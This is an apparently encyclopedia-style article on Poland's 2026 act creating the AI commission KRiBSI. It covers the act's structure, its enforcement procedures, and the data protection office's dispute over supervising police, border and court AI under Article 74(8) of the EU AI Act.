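# Poland's AI commission (KRiBSI) and the data protection office's objections

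## What EU law requires and how Poland's act was made

The Commission for the Development and Security of Artificial Intelligence (Polish initials KRiBSI) is responsible for enforcing the European Union's AI Act in Poland. While the law creating it was still a draft, Mirosław Wróblewski, the president of Poland's data protection office, objected that EU law pointed to his own office as the authority for AI used by police, border guards and courts, and that the planned design threatened his office's independence. The bill has since become law with its main design intact. *Ustawa z dnia 3 lipca 2026 r. o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026), the act of 3 July 2026 on artificial intelligence systems, was published in Poland's journal of laws, Dziennik Ustaw, on 27 July as item 1003.

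The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans a small number of practices and places its strictest other requirements on "high-risk" systems, many of which are listed in Annex III. Because it is an EU regulation, it binds companies and public bodies directly, so a national law need not repeat its definitions or duties but must establish who enforces them. Paula Skrzypecka, a specialist in technology law, commented in the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita (*Polska komisja ds. AI rozpocznie pracę w listopadzie*, 2026) that the Polish act does not change the substance of the EU rules, but that they will have real force in Poland once a body is working to apply them.

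### The authority every member state must have

That body is a market surveillance authority. The term comes from EU product law, where it means the national inspectorate that checks whether goods such as toys or machinery meet the rules and acts against those that do not. The reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu describes the AI Act's version as an extension of this model. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, such an authority can step in when a system poses a risk or breaks the rules, monitor it remotely, demand corrections and impose penalties. Anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement can complain to the authority, even if the system has not affected them.

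The European Commission's *Article 74* reproduces the official English wording of the law as it stood on 27 July 2026. Providers, meaning the companies that develop a system or have it developed, must give the authority access to their documentation and the data they used to train, validate and test a high-risk system. The authority can get the source code only if it makes a reasoned request, needs the code to judge whether the system meets the high-risk requirements, and has already tried tests and audits based on the provider's data and documents and found them exhausted or insufficient.

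The European Commission's *Article 70* requires each member state to have at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority. The notifying authority approves and monitors the organisations that certify AI systems before they go on sale. A state may have several market surveillance authorities, but one must serve as the single contact point for the public, other governments and EU institutions. All these authorities must work "independently, impartially and without bias".

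The staffing rule requires each authority to have enough permanently available people who together understand AI technologies and data, cybersecurity, health and safety risks, existing standards, fundamental rights and personal data protection. Even a regulator with no link to a data protection office therefore needs its own data protection expertise. The state must also reassess every year whether its authorities have the skills and resources they need.

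Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, and the European Commission warned that it could open infringement proceedings against those that did not. Poland missed the deadline by just over a year. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of the national preparations, found most member states behind schedule a week before the deadline. An undated version of the Commission's list of contact points has entries for only eight of the 27 states, not including Poland, and three of those entries were still awaiting final national adoption. EU legislators later cited the slow national set-up as one reason for amending the AI Act in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

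### Article 74(8), phrase by phrase

A government can choose its regulator freely for most AI systems. Recital 153, in the AI Act's explanatory preamble, allows states to appoint "any kind of public entity". Article 74 limits that choice in a few fields. For example, financial supervisors are the default authority for AI that banks and insurers use in direct connection with their financial services, though a state can choose another authority "in appropriate circumstances" if it ensures coordination. Wróblewski relied on Article 74(8), the strictest of these exceptions.

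It covers two groups of high-risk systems. The first is the biometric systems in point 1 of Annex III, but only "in so far as the systems are used for law enforcement purposes", for border management, or for "justice and democracy". The second is all the high-risk systems in points 6, 7 and 8, with no such restriction. The full list is in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, but the European Commission's worked examples give a better idea of what is at stake.

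Point 1 covers remote identification of people by their biometric data, sorting people by sensitive characteristics, and emotion recognition. The European Commission's *Biometrics* gives the example of a system that identifies a burglary suspect from an image taken by a security camera on private property. If police use such a system, Article 74(8) applies. A call centre that reads customers' moods from their voices is also using a point 1 system, but not for any of the listed purposes, so the state keeps its ordinary freedom of choice. Point 1 does not cover simple verification, such as when an officer at the roadside compares a driver's fingerprint with the one stored on the driver's identity card.

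Point 6 covers law enforcement, including lie detectors, tools for judging the reliability of evidence, estimates of whether someone will reoffend, and profiling during investigations. It also covers tools meant to protect people. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* gives the example of software that combines victim statements, police reports, restraining orders and social services records to estimate how much danger a domestic violence victim is in. A bad estimate can leave the victim without protection. Point 6 does not cover maps that predict burglaries by neighbourhood, as long as they make no predictions about particular people.

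Point 7 covers migration, asylum and border control. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* describes a system that calculates a risk score from a traveller's personal history, travel patterns and watch-list matches. Border guards use the score to decide whether to send that person for further checks. Forecasts of overall migration flows are outside the category, again because they do not assess an identifiable person.

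Point 8 covers both the administration of justice and elections. The first part concerns courts and alternative dispute resolution. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* includes a system that analyses the facts and submissions in a case, finds the relevant law and drafts the judgment. Software that only transcribes a hearing is not covered. The second part concerns elections, and includes an app that asks voters for their opinions and recommends the closest party. "AI used by police, border guards and courts" is therefore a slightly inaccurate shorthand for Article 74(8) systems, because a political party or a private developer can be covered too.

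Member states must designate one of two kinds of authority as the market surveillance authority for these systems. The first is a data protection supervisory authority competent under either the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers most handling of personal data, or Directive (EU) 2016/680, the Law Enforcement Directive, which covers police and criminal justice. The second is "any other authority designated pursuant to the same conditions" as those in Articles 41 to 44 of the Law Enforcement Directive, which deal with the independence of data protection supervisors.

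The word "or" lets a government pass over its data protection office for certain high-risk systems, provided the authority it chooses instead meets the directive's conditions. With financial AI, by contrast, it could choose any agency and promise good coordination. *Unfinished Architecture?*, a critical analysis of the Polish bill by Paweł Hajduk, a lawyer who teaches at Cardinal Stefan Wyszyński University in Warsaw, overstates the requirement by treating the AI Act as obliging states to designate data protection authorities for those high-risk systems. Wróblewski's claim to them therefore depends on how strong the case is that KRiBSI fails to meet the directive's conditions.

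The preamble helps to explain why the requirements are stricter. Under the European Commission's *Recital 159*, an authority supervising biometric systems in these fields should be able to obtain all the personal data being processed and act with "complete independence". An inspector of police software may have to look through files on suspects, victims and witnesses, and the police are part of the same state that appoints the inspector.

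Paragraph 8 ends by protecting the courts. Market surveillance "shall in no way affect the independence of judicial authorities" or interfere with what they do "when acting in their judicial capacity". This most naturally means that a regulator may examine whether a judgment-drafting tool meets the AI Act's requirements, but may not question the judgment a court reached with its help. The limit applies to any authority a state chooses, including a data protection office. The Digital Omnibus did not change paragraph 8.

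### The data protection office and the ministry

UODO, the Personal Data Protection Office, supervises compliance with the GDPR in Poland. Legally, the supervisory authority is the president of the office rather than the office itself, so Polish statutes give powers and duties to the president. The Sejm, the lower house of parliament, appoints the president for four years with the consent of the Senate, the upper house. Wróblewski, a lawyer who previously worked for Poland's human rights ombudsman, has held the post since January 2024.

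The Ministry of Digital Affairs, which wrote the bill, was on the other side of the argument. Its head, Krzysztof Gawkowski, who is also a deputy prime minister, argued for the bill in the Sejm, and his deputy Dariusz Standerski has explained the plans for setting up KRiBSI. According to Hajduk, the June 2025 draft also gave the digital minister a role in the system as the notifying authority, with the Polish Centre for Accreditation handling the technical side.

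### From first draft to statute

The ministry published its first draft in October 2024. Hajduk notes that this version made UODO a member of KRiBSI. Revised drafts followed in 2025, and by June they no longer did so. KRiBSI would still be a collective body with other regulators represented on it, but UODO would be a "cooperating authority" that could attend meetings and advise but not vote.

In a smaller dispute at the same time, the government initially left UODO off its required list of fundamental rights bodies, the public bodies that can demand documentation on high-risk systems under Article 77 of the AI Act. It added the office in May 2025, after two letters of protest. Hajduk sees the omission as an early sign that the office was being sidelined. That may be right, although the government did correct the list, whereas it never restored the office's seat.

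In July 2025 UODO issued a formal opinion on the June draft. By Hajduk's account, it sharply criticised the advisory role as inadequate and argued that it needed a real part in decisions, not just cooperation, to enforce the AI Act's rules on data. In its explanatory memorandum to the same draft, the ministry had envisaged that further sectoral authorities might become market surveillance authorities once EU guidance on high-risk systems was out. The bill was still inside the government when the EU deadline of 2 August passed, and the Council of Ministers did not adopt it until 31 March 2026.

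Parliament was quicker, and the Sejm passed the bill on 11 June 2026 by 421 votes to 3, with 18 abstentions (Rzeczpospolita, *Obywatele będą mogli skarżyć łamanie przepisów o AI. Sejm przyjął ustawę*, 2026). The margin shows that the dispute over UODO's role did not divide the chamber along party lines.

The Senate then amended the bill. A Polish statute carries the date on which the Sejm finished its work on it, and this one is dated 3 July rather than 11 June, so the Sejm must have returned to the bill to deal with the Senate's amendments. Compared with the version sent to the Senate, the Sejm's *Ustawa z dnia 11 czerwca 2026 r. o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026), the published act seems to have lost one article somewhere between 26 and 58, because cross-references to later provisions fall by one. The rule on complaints, for example, moves from Article 59 to Article 58. The provisions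 at the centre of Wróblewski's complaint did not change. Article 5 still makes KRiBSI the market surveillance authority and single contact point, Article 19 still lists its members without UODO, and the clause in Article 20 on cooperation with UODO's president is word for word the same.

President Karol Nawrocki's signature became public on 24 July, and the act was published on 27 July. It took effect in steps. The ministry's duty to prepare an office for KRiBSI began the day after publication. Most of the institutional rules came into force on 11 August. From that date, parliament had two months to appoint a chair, and the chair had three months to call a first meeting. Standerski told Rzeczpospolita in July that the chair would therefore be appointed in October and the commission would start work in November. The rules on inspections, proceedings and fines, which companies were likely to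 notice, were due to take effect three months after publication, in late October.

So did the changes to other statutes, including a new one-sentence Article 59a of the data protection act, recorded in Dziennik Ustaw, which obliges UODO's president to cooperate with KRiBSI. KRiBSI's matching duty under the act had been in force since August, so for about eleven weeks it was legally required to cooperate with UODO while UODO had no such duty in return. This probably caused no difficulty, since KRiBSI was still being set up.

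## How the new commission is built and why the ministry wanted it

Under Article 19 of the act in Dziennik Ustaw, KRiBSI has seven members: a chair, two deputy chairs and four people chosen by existing regulators. Those regulators are the competition and consumer protection office (UOKiK), the financial supervision authority (KNF), the broadcasting council (KRRiT) and the electronic communications office (UKE). The chair and deputies draw a salary and may not hold another job except in teaching or research. The other four get no pay for their work on KRiBSI.

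### The chair and the votes

The Sejm appoints the chair for five years with the Senate's consent, and nobody may serve more than two terms. If the Senate does not vote within a month, it is treated as having consented (Article 28). Candidates need a master's degree, a substantial record in AI and at least three years in management at an organisation working in computing.

Article 30 allows the chair to be dismissed only for conviction for an intentional crime, a ban on holding senior public posts, resignation, loss of Polish citizenship, an illness lasting more than three months, or breaking the rules on outside work and conflicts of interest. The Sejm therefore cannot remove a chair because it dislikes KRiBSI's decisions. A dismissal over outside work or conflicts of interest also needs a request from the Social Council for AI, an advisory body of 9 to 15 people. Ombudsmen, business groups,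 unions, universities and charities nominate candidates for the council, and KRiBSI makes the final selection, so the chair helps to choose the only body that can request her dismissal on those grounds.

If the chair dies or the Sejm dismisses her, the digital minister decides which deputy stands in until parliament appoints a successor (Article 29).

The chair appoints the deputies, also for five years, from a shortlist of up to three people. A five-person panel draws up the shortlist after an open competition. The chair names two of the panel's members, and the Social Council, the president of UODO and the president of the Polish Academy of Sciences name one each.

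KRiBSI decides by simple majority in an open vote with at least five members present, and the chair's vote settles a tie (Article 21). If the chair and both deputies vote together, they therefore win 3 to 2 when five members attend and win on the casting vote when six attend. When all seven attend, the regulators' four members can outvote them only if all four vote the same way, because a single abstention produces a tie. The three still need at least two of the other four to attend to reach the five-member minimum.

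The act has no special procedure for choosing the first deputies. Since the Social Council sends someone to the selection panel, KRiBSI apparently has to set up the Council before it can get its deputies. Until then, the chair and the regulators' four members make up exactly a quorum, so one absence prevents a decision.

### Staff from the ministry

Much of the argument inside the government was about who would work for the commission's seven members. *Building a centralised national AI authority*, a study of the Polish drafts by the think tank interface, reports that the September 2025 version gave KRiBSI its own Bureau, a separate organisation that would have had 100 employees by 2027. The whole plan would have cost 448.15 million złoty (about €105 million) over ten years.

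The Ministry of Finance objected that the AI Act did not require a new agency. It suggested giving the work to a unit inside the Ministry of Digital Affairs, and later proposed housing KRiBSI in the telecoms regulator, UKE. The digital ministry responded by sending a government committee two versions of the bill, one with the Bureau and one without. The committee approved the version without it on 12 February 2026. The planned staff fell to 70 and the ten-year cost to about 278 million złoty. The published act limits spending to a total of 247.79 million złoty for 2026 to 2035, a little over half the original figure.

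Under Article 43, the ministry's office provides KRiBSI's administration, and a dedicated unit of ministry employees does its day-to-day work. KRiBSI can authorise these employees to act in its name, but only KRiBSI itself can issue formal orders and decisions in infringement cases. The employees are legally independent while they carry out authorised tasks, but the ministry's director general handles their employment and only has to cooperate with the chair. As interface points out, a January 2026 draft gave the chair exclusive control over the unit's personnel matters, but the ministry had removed this provision by late February.

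The ministry (Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji) wrote in the bill's explanatory memorandum, the Sejm's *Uzasadnienie*, that the minister could not be the AI regulator because the AI Act requires the supervisor to be independent of the government administration. The final design keeps the decisions away from the minister but leaves the staff and the money with the ministry. KRiBSI's website gives its address as ul. Królewska 27 in Warsaw, which is also the address on the ministry's letterhead.

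Seventy people is not a small staff by European standards. Spain's AI agency had about 30 in mid-2025, and the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most general AI models for the whole EU, has more than 125. Losing the Bureau probably affects KRiBSI's independence more than its capacity.

### From a complaint to a fine

Suppose a call-centre worker discovers that her employer's software rates her mood from her voice. The AI Act bans emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons, so the employer is probably breaking the law.

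She can send KRiBSI a complaint that describes the system, the facts and why she thinks there is an infringement (Article 59). She does not become a party to any proceedings that follow, because the only parties are those against whom KRiBSI opens them (Article 60). The act gives her no right to appeal if KRiBSI decides to do nothing.

KRiBSI can open proceedings straight away or inspect the employer first. An inspection normally takes place remotely, at least seven days after the employer receives notice. If KRiBSI has good reason to suspect harm to life, health, safety or fundamental rights, it can skip the notice period and send inspectors to the premises (Article 49). Inspectors are ministry employees with an authorisation signed by the chair. They can demand documents, emails and access to computer systems, including the employer's data in another company's cloud (Articles 50 to 52).

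The employer has 14 days to sign the inspection report or object to it. If the inspector has found infringements, KRiBSI issues recommendations and normally allows at least 30 days to carry them out (Article 57). An employer that ignores them faces formal proceedings, which can last up to six months. During the proceedings, KRiBSI can issue a warning listing the steps the employer should take, and the employer must report back within 21 days. If the employer does not take those steps, KRiBSI can publish that fact and order the employer to inform the affected workers (Article 61).

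KRiBSI has a faster procedure for emergencies. If a system poses an immediate risk to life, health, safety or fundamental rights, KRiBSI can order the operator to stop using it, and the proceedings may last no more than seven days (Article 63). Disobeying the order is an offence.

The employer can also ask for a settlement, but it must stop the infringement, disclose all relevant facts and give up its right of appeal. In return, KRiBSI can reduce the fine by 20 to 70 per cent, or by 30 to 90 per cent if the employer reported itself (Articles 70, 74 and 84). In exceptional circumstances, KRiBSI can waive the penalty.

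An employer cannot settle if its conduct led to death or serious injury, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious damage to property or the environment. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident also includes breaches of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, but the Polish act does not rule out a settlement for these. An employer that had monitored its workers' emotions could therefore probably settle.

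If there is no settlement, KRiBSI issues a decision ordering the employer to undo the effects of the infringement within 14 days (Article 62), and can fine the employer (Article 104). The Polish act takes the amounts of its fines from Article 99 of the AI Act. The maximum for a banned practice is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. Most other infringements carry a maximum of €15 million or 3 per cent.

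An employer with a turnover of €1 billion could face a fine of up to €70 million. If KRiBSI planned a €10 million fine, an ordinary settlement would reduce it to between €3 million and €8 million. Fines go to the state budget, so KRiBSI does not gain from imposing higher ones.

The employer has one month to appeal to the Court of Competition and Consumer Protection, part of Warsaw's Regional Court, and pays a flat fee of 1,000 złoty (Articles 109, 115 and 120). It files the appeal through KRiBSI, which has 14 days to change its decision if it agrees with the employer. The employer does not have to pay the fine while the appeal is pending. The court can change the decision or annul it.

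### The ministry's case for a single new regulator

The ministry's strongest argument concerned staff. Article 70(3) of the AI Act requires every market surveillance authority to have expertise ranging from AI to fundamental rights. The ministry wrote in the memorandum that no Polish institution met the Act's requirements for either legal status or staff qualifications. If several regulators shared the work, the state would have to pay for the full range of experts at each one, and the regulators would compete for the few AI specialists in Poland.

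The ministry added that existing regulators already had enough to do. It said UOKiK, UKE and UODO had recently taken on serious new duties under EU law.

The Prime Minister's Chancellery objected that UODO and other regulators have a legal status comparable to KRiBSI's. The appointment rules support the Chancellery, since the Sejm chooses KRiBSI's chair the same way it chooses UODO's president. UODO also has its own office, while KRiBSI lost its office when the ministry dropped the Bureau.

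The ministry's point about staff is a partial reply, since UODO might have had the right legal status and still lacked engineers who could test an AI system. But a new body would have started without engineers too, so the state had to hire them in any case and could have placed them in an existing regulator or a new one. Avoiding duplication is a good reason to have one regulator rather than several, but it does not require that regulator to be new.

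The ministry also cited public support. In April 2024 it held a three-week open consultation on its plans for the law, and it reported that a large majority of respondents wanted a new supervisory body. This is weak evidence, since people who choose to respond to an open consultation are not a representative sample. Respondents who wanted a new body also did not necessarily support one on which UODO has no vote.

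The ministry cited Spain as its foreign example. Spain set up a specialised AI agency, AESIA, in 2023, but according to interface, the country divides market surveillance among seven bodies, including its data protection agency and its central bank. Its example therefore supports creating a new agency, but not giving that agency all of the market surveillance work.

Few other countries have chosen a single authority. interface found that nine member states had formally designated their authorities by early 2026 and that ten more, including Poland, had published proposals. Poland's act brings the number of designations to at least ten. Of the 19 countries, only Poland and Lithuania had chosen a single authority for market surveillance. Lithuania gave the work to its existing communications regulator, much as the Ministry of Finance had wanted Poland to do. The other 17 divided the work among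 several bodies. Germany and Hungary had two each, Sweden 11, Ireland and Latvia 13 each, and France 14.

The Polish choice may still be right, since a single regulator can interpret the AI Act consistently and companies know whom to ask. The main danger is that it will know too little about the fields in which people use AI. interface gives the example of Norway, where the same examiners once supervised both banks and insurers, and the loss of specialist knowledge outweighed the gain in consistency. The regulators' four seats on KRiBSI are meant to reduce this problem. They bring in knowledge of consumer markets, finance, media and telecoms, but not of policing, health care or education.

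The ministry still expected sectoral authorities to join KRiBSI later. In the memorandum it wrote that the bill did not cover high-risk systems, and named medicine, transport, public security and borders among the fields still to be added. This is in tension with its argument about costs, because each body that becomes a market surveillance authority will need the full range of expertise in Article 70(3), which is the duplication the ministry wanted to avoid.

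### KRiBSI's first months

Parliament chose the first chair quickly. On 4 September 2026 the Sejm changed its rules of procedure so that its speaker or any 35 deputies could nominate a candidate, as Łozińska reported in *Kto pokieruje komisją ds. sztucznej inteligencji?* (2026). A week later, Pamela Krzypkowska, deputy director of the GovTech department at the Ministry of Digital Affairs, was still the only candidate, according to Łozińska's *Kto pokieruje polskim nadzorem nad sztuczną inteligencją?* (2026).

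Krzypkowska studied mathematics and computing at the Warsaw University of Technology and philosophy at the University of Warsaw, and once worked for Microsoft. She had run the ministry's research and innovation department, where she was responsible for the Polish language model PLLuM and for building two AI computing centres. She had also helped write the government's AI policy. She knew the field well, but she came from the ministry that had written the bill and would supply her staff.

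At a public Senate hearing on 15 September, civil society representatives asked her about KRiBSI's independence, its support for businesses and the safety of elections. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Pierwsze kontrole sztucznej inteligencji już w planie* (2026), she presented KRiBSI mainly as a regulator that would help companies use AI safely rather than punish them. Her priority was regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test AI under supervision before they sell it. Under the act, a sandbox runs for 6 to 12 months and is free for small and medium-sized businesses.

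She also named emotion recognition at work as one of the first targets for inspections, along with tools that generate sexual images of children and apps that "undress" people in photographs, both of which EU law bans from 2 December 2026. She later told a Sejm committee that she wanted to check whether deepfakes were properly labelled. None of these plans concerns the AI used by police, border guards and courts, which was the focus of Wróblewski's objection.

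The Sejm elected her on 18 September by 271 votes to 24, with 140 abstentions, as reported in Rzeczpospolita's *Sejm* (2026). Only three deputies had voted against the bill in June, so deputies agreed much more broadly on creating KRiBSI than on who should lead it. The Senate also had to consent, and presumably had done so by 30 September, when an interview in Rzeczpospolita described her as the chair. Its silence could not have counted as consent until mid-October.

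In Rzeczpospolita's interview *Szefowa Komisji ds. AI* (2026), the commission's head also said that people who talk about AI agents taking control treat software too much like a person, and that responsibility lies with those who design and train it. She wanted to focus on present dangers, such as a badly used system deciding who gets a job. According to the headline, the first complaints were already coming in, almost a month before the Polish rules on handling complaints took effect.

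KRiBSI held its first sitting no later than 2 November, ahead of the legal deadline of 11 November. By then, it had launched its online services, and its website had pages for complaints and for requests for individual opinions, which are binding rulings on how the law applies to a particular case. It had also begun recruiting for the Social Council. The panel needs a representative of the council before it can select the deputy chairs.

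## Who supervises AI used by police, border guards and courts

KRiBSI has started work, but it is still unclear whether it may supervise systems covered by Article 74(8) of the AI Act. The articles of the Polish act that define its role do not mention that paragraph. Earlier drafts mentioned it in a clause that Wróblewski criticised, and he welcomed its removal.

### The cooperation clause

The October 2024 draft made KRiBSI the market surveillance authority for AI systems in general. It required only that KRiBSI cooperate with UODO's president on the matters covered by Article 74(8). In a letter to Gawkowski late that year, Wróblewski argued that this failed to implement the EU rule.

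EU regulations normally apply without national legislation, he wrote, but this paragraph tells member states to designate an authority. UODO could therefore supervise these systems only if the Polish legislature gave it that role. The legislature also had to name the body specified in Article 74(8), or Poland risked being accused of implementing EU law incorrectly.

The point about designation is sound, but the point about choice is overstated. The letter lists both of the paragraph's options, a data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions, but then treats them as a single option.

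Wróblewski also relied on Statement 3/2024 of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. In July 2024 the Board recommended that member states choose those authorities to supervise high-risk systems in law enforcement, border management, justice and democratic processes. It also asked states to consider them for other high-risk systems and to make them the single contact point wherever they became market surveillance authorities. Its main reason was that most AI systems process personal data.

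The statement supports Wróblewski less than it seems to. The Board's members represent data protection authorities, so they were recommending that states choose their own institutions, and the recommendation makes sense only if states are free to choose others.

The next draft kept the clause, and UODO took a harder position. In its comments, it claimed "exclusive competence" over Article 74(8) systems. It quoted the paragraph up to the mention of data protection authorities but left out the alternative that follows.

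### What the ministry answered

Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's *Tabela uwag do projektu ustawy o systemach sztucznej inteligencji (UC71)* lists each comment on the second draft with the ministry's response. The ministry told UODO that the bill was meant to keep the two regulators' work separate, with UODO handling matters under the GDPR and KRiBSI handling matters under the AI Act. It gave the same reply to Pracodawcy RP, an employers' organisation that had also asked for UODO's role in AI supervision to be spelled out.

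This does not answer the objection, because Article 74(8) of the AI Act allows a data protection authority to enforce the AI Act itself. Dividing the work according to which law each authority enforces assumes that Poland has already chosen a different authority for the AI Act.

The ministry had responded differently to UODO's comments on the first draft, saying that the bill covered only the rules due to apply from 2 August 2025 and that a later bill would deal with high-risk systems. UODO complained that it could not plan the staff and money it might need because it had not heard when work on that later bill would begin or what it would contain. The ministry gave no such details in its response, but it told a trade union that any legislation needed on high-risk systems would come by 2 August 2026.

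By spring 2026 the ministry no longer gave a date. According to the explanatory memorandum sent to the Sejm, the rules bringing in other authorities had first depended on European Commission guidelines about high-risk systems, and now also depended on the Digital Omnibus, which was still under negotiation.

The two answers are hard to reconcile. The published act fits the answer that KRiBSI handles everything under the AI Act, which would mean the government has already decided who supervises police systems. The memorandum fits the answer that a later bill will decide, in which case KRiBSI's authority over those systems is provisional at best.

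### Why Wróblewski welcomed the deletion

The bill that the Council of Ministers adopted on 31 March 2026 no longer contained the clause on Article 74(8). In April, Wróblewski welcomed the change in a letter to the Sejm's administration, copied to Standerski. He wrote that UODO had repeatedly described these systems as its exclusive responsibility, and again quoted the paragraph without its second option.

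The deletion did not put UODO in charge of police systems. His reasoning is understandable, because the deleted duty on KRiBSI to "cooperate" with UODO on these systems had implied that KRiBSI was in charge of them. But the deletion can just as easily mean that KRiBSI supervises them without having to involve UODO specifically.

The final text in Dziennik Ustaw supports the less favourable interpretation. Article 20 requires KRiBSI to cooperate with the financial supervisor on matters under Article 74(6) of the AI Act, and with the competition office and other product regulators on matters under Article 74(1) to (5). For UODO, the article mentions only regulatory sandboxes and matters specified in the Polish act. KRiBSI must still cooperate with UODO as one of the listed fundamental rights bodies, but that duty does not determine who makes the decisions.

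### The new EU dates

According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, the day Poland published its own act. One of the ministry's two reasons for waiting therefore ended that day.

The omnibus did not change Article 74(8), but it postponed the duties that an authority would enforce. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for Annex III systems, including those for biometrics and migration. The original date was 2 August 2026. COBALT's *digital omnibus on ai* lists law enforcement and border control under the same new date.

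The omnibus also gives the European Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for some systems built on general-purpose models, where the same company or group developed both. Recital 31, in the Official Journal of the European Union, keeps users outside that company or group under national supervision and allows exceptions for fields with their own supervisors. If a Polish court bought a judgment-drafting tool from the company that trained the underlying model, a national authority would still have to supervise how the court used it.

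### A search through recorded footage

Suppose the police search a week of recorded footage from railway stations for a man wanted for robbery. Their software compares a photograph of him with the faces in the footage and ranks the likely matches. This is remote biometric identification for law enforcement, so Article 74(8) applies.

Once the high-risk rules take effect, the developer will have to show that the software meets requirements on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Under Article 26(10) of the AI Act, the police must also seek permission from a court or an administrative authority for a targeted search like this one, either beforehand or within 48 hours. They must document each use of the software in the police file and report every year to both the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority. UODO is the data protection authority, but Poland also needs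 a valid market surveillance authority to receive the reports.

The Article 74(8) authority may have to assess biometric software before the police can use it. A developer of a biometric system can assess its own product if it fully follows approved technical standards. Otherwise it needs an outside assessment, usually from a certification body of its choice. For systems meant for law enforcement, immigration or asylum authorities, Article 43 of the AI Act assigns that outside assessment to the Article 74(8) authority, which must therefore be able to test face-matching software as well as inspect the police.

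Software that the police already use may have longer to comply. Cuatrecasas notes that the omnibus clarifies the grace period for older systems in Article 111(2). In the AI Act's original text, that article gave high-risk systems intended for public authorities until 2 August 2030 to comply.

The AI Act's bans already apply, and Article 74(8) does not cover them because it concerns only high-risk systems. If the police software relied on a database built by indiscriminately collecting faces from the internet, KRiBSI could investigate the suspected breach without first settling its dispute with UODO.

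### Whether UODO is competent anyway

Wróblewski's 2026 letter suggests that the AI Act gives UODO authority over the station search, regardless of the Polish act. EU law takes priority over conflicting national law, so a court might refuse to apply the Polish provision that makes KRiBSI the authority for these systems.

That would not automatically transfer the power to UODO. An EU rule can normally have direct effect only if it is clear and unconditional. Article 74(8) requires the state to choose between two kinds of authority, and Poland's legislature has not chosen UODO. Wróblewski himself wrote in a 2024 letter that UODO's role required a decision by the national legislature.

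Another passage in the 2026 letter weakens Wróblewski's claim. He asked parliament to write UODO's role as a fundamental rights body into the data protection act, citing the constitutional principle that public authorities act on the basis of law and within its limits. That role mainly lets UODO obtain documents. If it should have an explicit basis in statute, the much greater power to order the police to stop using a system needs one even more.

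UODO could still examine the station search under data protection law, including whether the police had a lawful reason to process thousands of travellers' faces and how long they kept the results. As a fundamental rights body, it can also request an inspection under Article 49 of the Polish act, under which KRiBSI "opens" inspections on such requests. But if UODO tried to order the software's withdrawal under the AI Act, the police could reply that Polish law gives the necessary procedure and powers to KRiBSI.

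The claim is even weaker for courts, because the GDPR stops data protection authorities from supervising how courts process personal data when acting in their judicial capacity. UODO therefore has less experience relevant to supervising a tool that drafts judgments.

### Whether KRiBSI meets the directive's conditions

KRiBSI has a good case under the Polish act. Article 5 makes it the market surveillance authority for AI systems without excluding those in Article 74(8). Article 6, which lists its tasks, refers to a separate rule for the special services, so the drafters made an exception where they wanted one. Article 20 also requires KRiBSI to cooperate with the Prosecutor General on AI used to prosecute offenders. Hajduk found that the June 2025 draft also included the Prosecutor General among the cooperating bodies. The duty to cooperate would make little sense if KRiBSI had no role in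 criminal justice, although part of it could concern banned practices.

This arrangement complies with EU law only if KRiBSI meets the conditions in Articles 41 to 44 of the Law Enforcement Directive. Article 41 requires the supervisor to be an independent public authority, and Articles 42 to 44 set out what independence involves. The Polish act compares with the most relevant conditions as follows.

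| Law Enforcement Directive | KRiBSI |
|---|---|
| Parliament, the government, the head of state or an independent body appoints each member by a transparent procedure | Parliament appoints the chair, who appoints the deputies after a competition. Four regulators name one member each, and the act sets no procedure for this |
| Members serve for at least four years | The chair and deputies serve for five years. The act sets no term for the other four |
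| The state can dismiss a member only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the job | The act limits the grounds for dismissing the chair, but has no similar list for the other six |
| The authority chooses its own staff, who take direction only from its members | Ministry employees do the work, and the ministry's director general handles their employment |
| The authority has a separate, public annual budget, which may be part of the state budget | KRiBSI has an annual financial plan, but its money comes from the digital minister's part of the state budget |

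The chair's position meets the conditions fairly well, but the deputies have less protection. Article 34 bases their employment on "appointment" under the Labour Code, which normally allows whoever appointed them to dismiss them at any time. The bodies that chose the regulators' four members could presumably also replace them at any time. The act declares all seven members independent but does little to protect the independence of these six.

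Staffing is the clearest problem. Article 42(5) of the directive requires an authority to choose its own employees and have exclusive direction over them. The ministry employees who work for KRiBSI are legally independent, which protects them against direct orders about a case, but their careers still depend on the ministry. If KRiBSI lacks the expertise that the AI Act requires, the digital minister must act to remedy this (Article 27).

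The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar arrangement in *Commission v Austria* (2012), one of the judgments that Wróblewski cited in 2024. Austria's data protection commission had its office inside the Federal Chancellery and used Chancellery officials as staff. The court found that this left room for influence over the commission's decisions and undermined its independence. The case arose under an older directive that lacked today's explicit rule on staff, which makes KRiBSI's position harder to defend. The Austrian commission supervised the Chancellery itself, whereas the Polish police answer to the interior ministry, but both Polish ministries belong to the same government.

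The budget is a less serious problem. In the Austrian case, the court accepted that a supervisor's money could come under a ministry's budget, provided this did not compromise its independence. The current directive requires a supervisor to have a separate budget, though this can be part of the state budget. KRiBSI's annual plan may not meet this requirement. Under Article 26 of the Polish act, the financial part of KRiBSI's annual report is based on spending from part 27 of the state budget, which covers the digital minister's field. The chair and deputies are also paid from part 27.

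It is difficult to read "the same conditions" in Article 74(8) of the AI Act as requiring only a similar overall level of independence, rather than compliance with every clause of the directive, though the ministry could argue for that reading. Article 70 already requires every market surveillance authority to be independent, so the reference to the directive would then add almost nothing.

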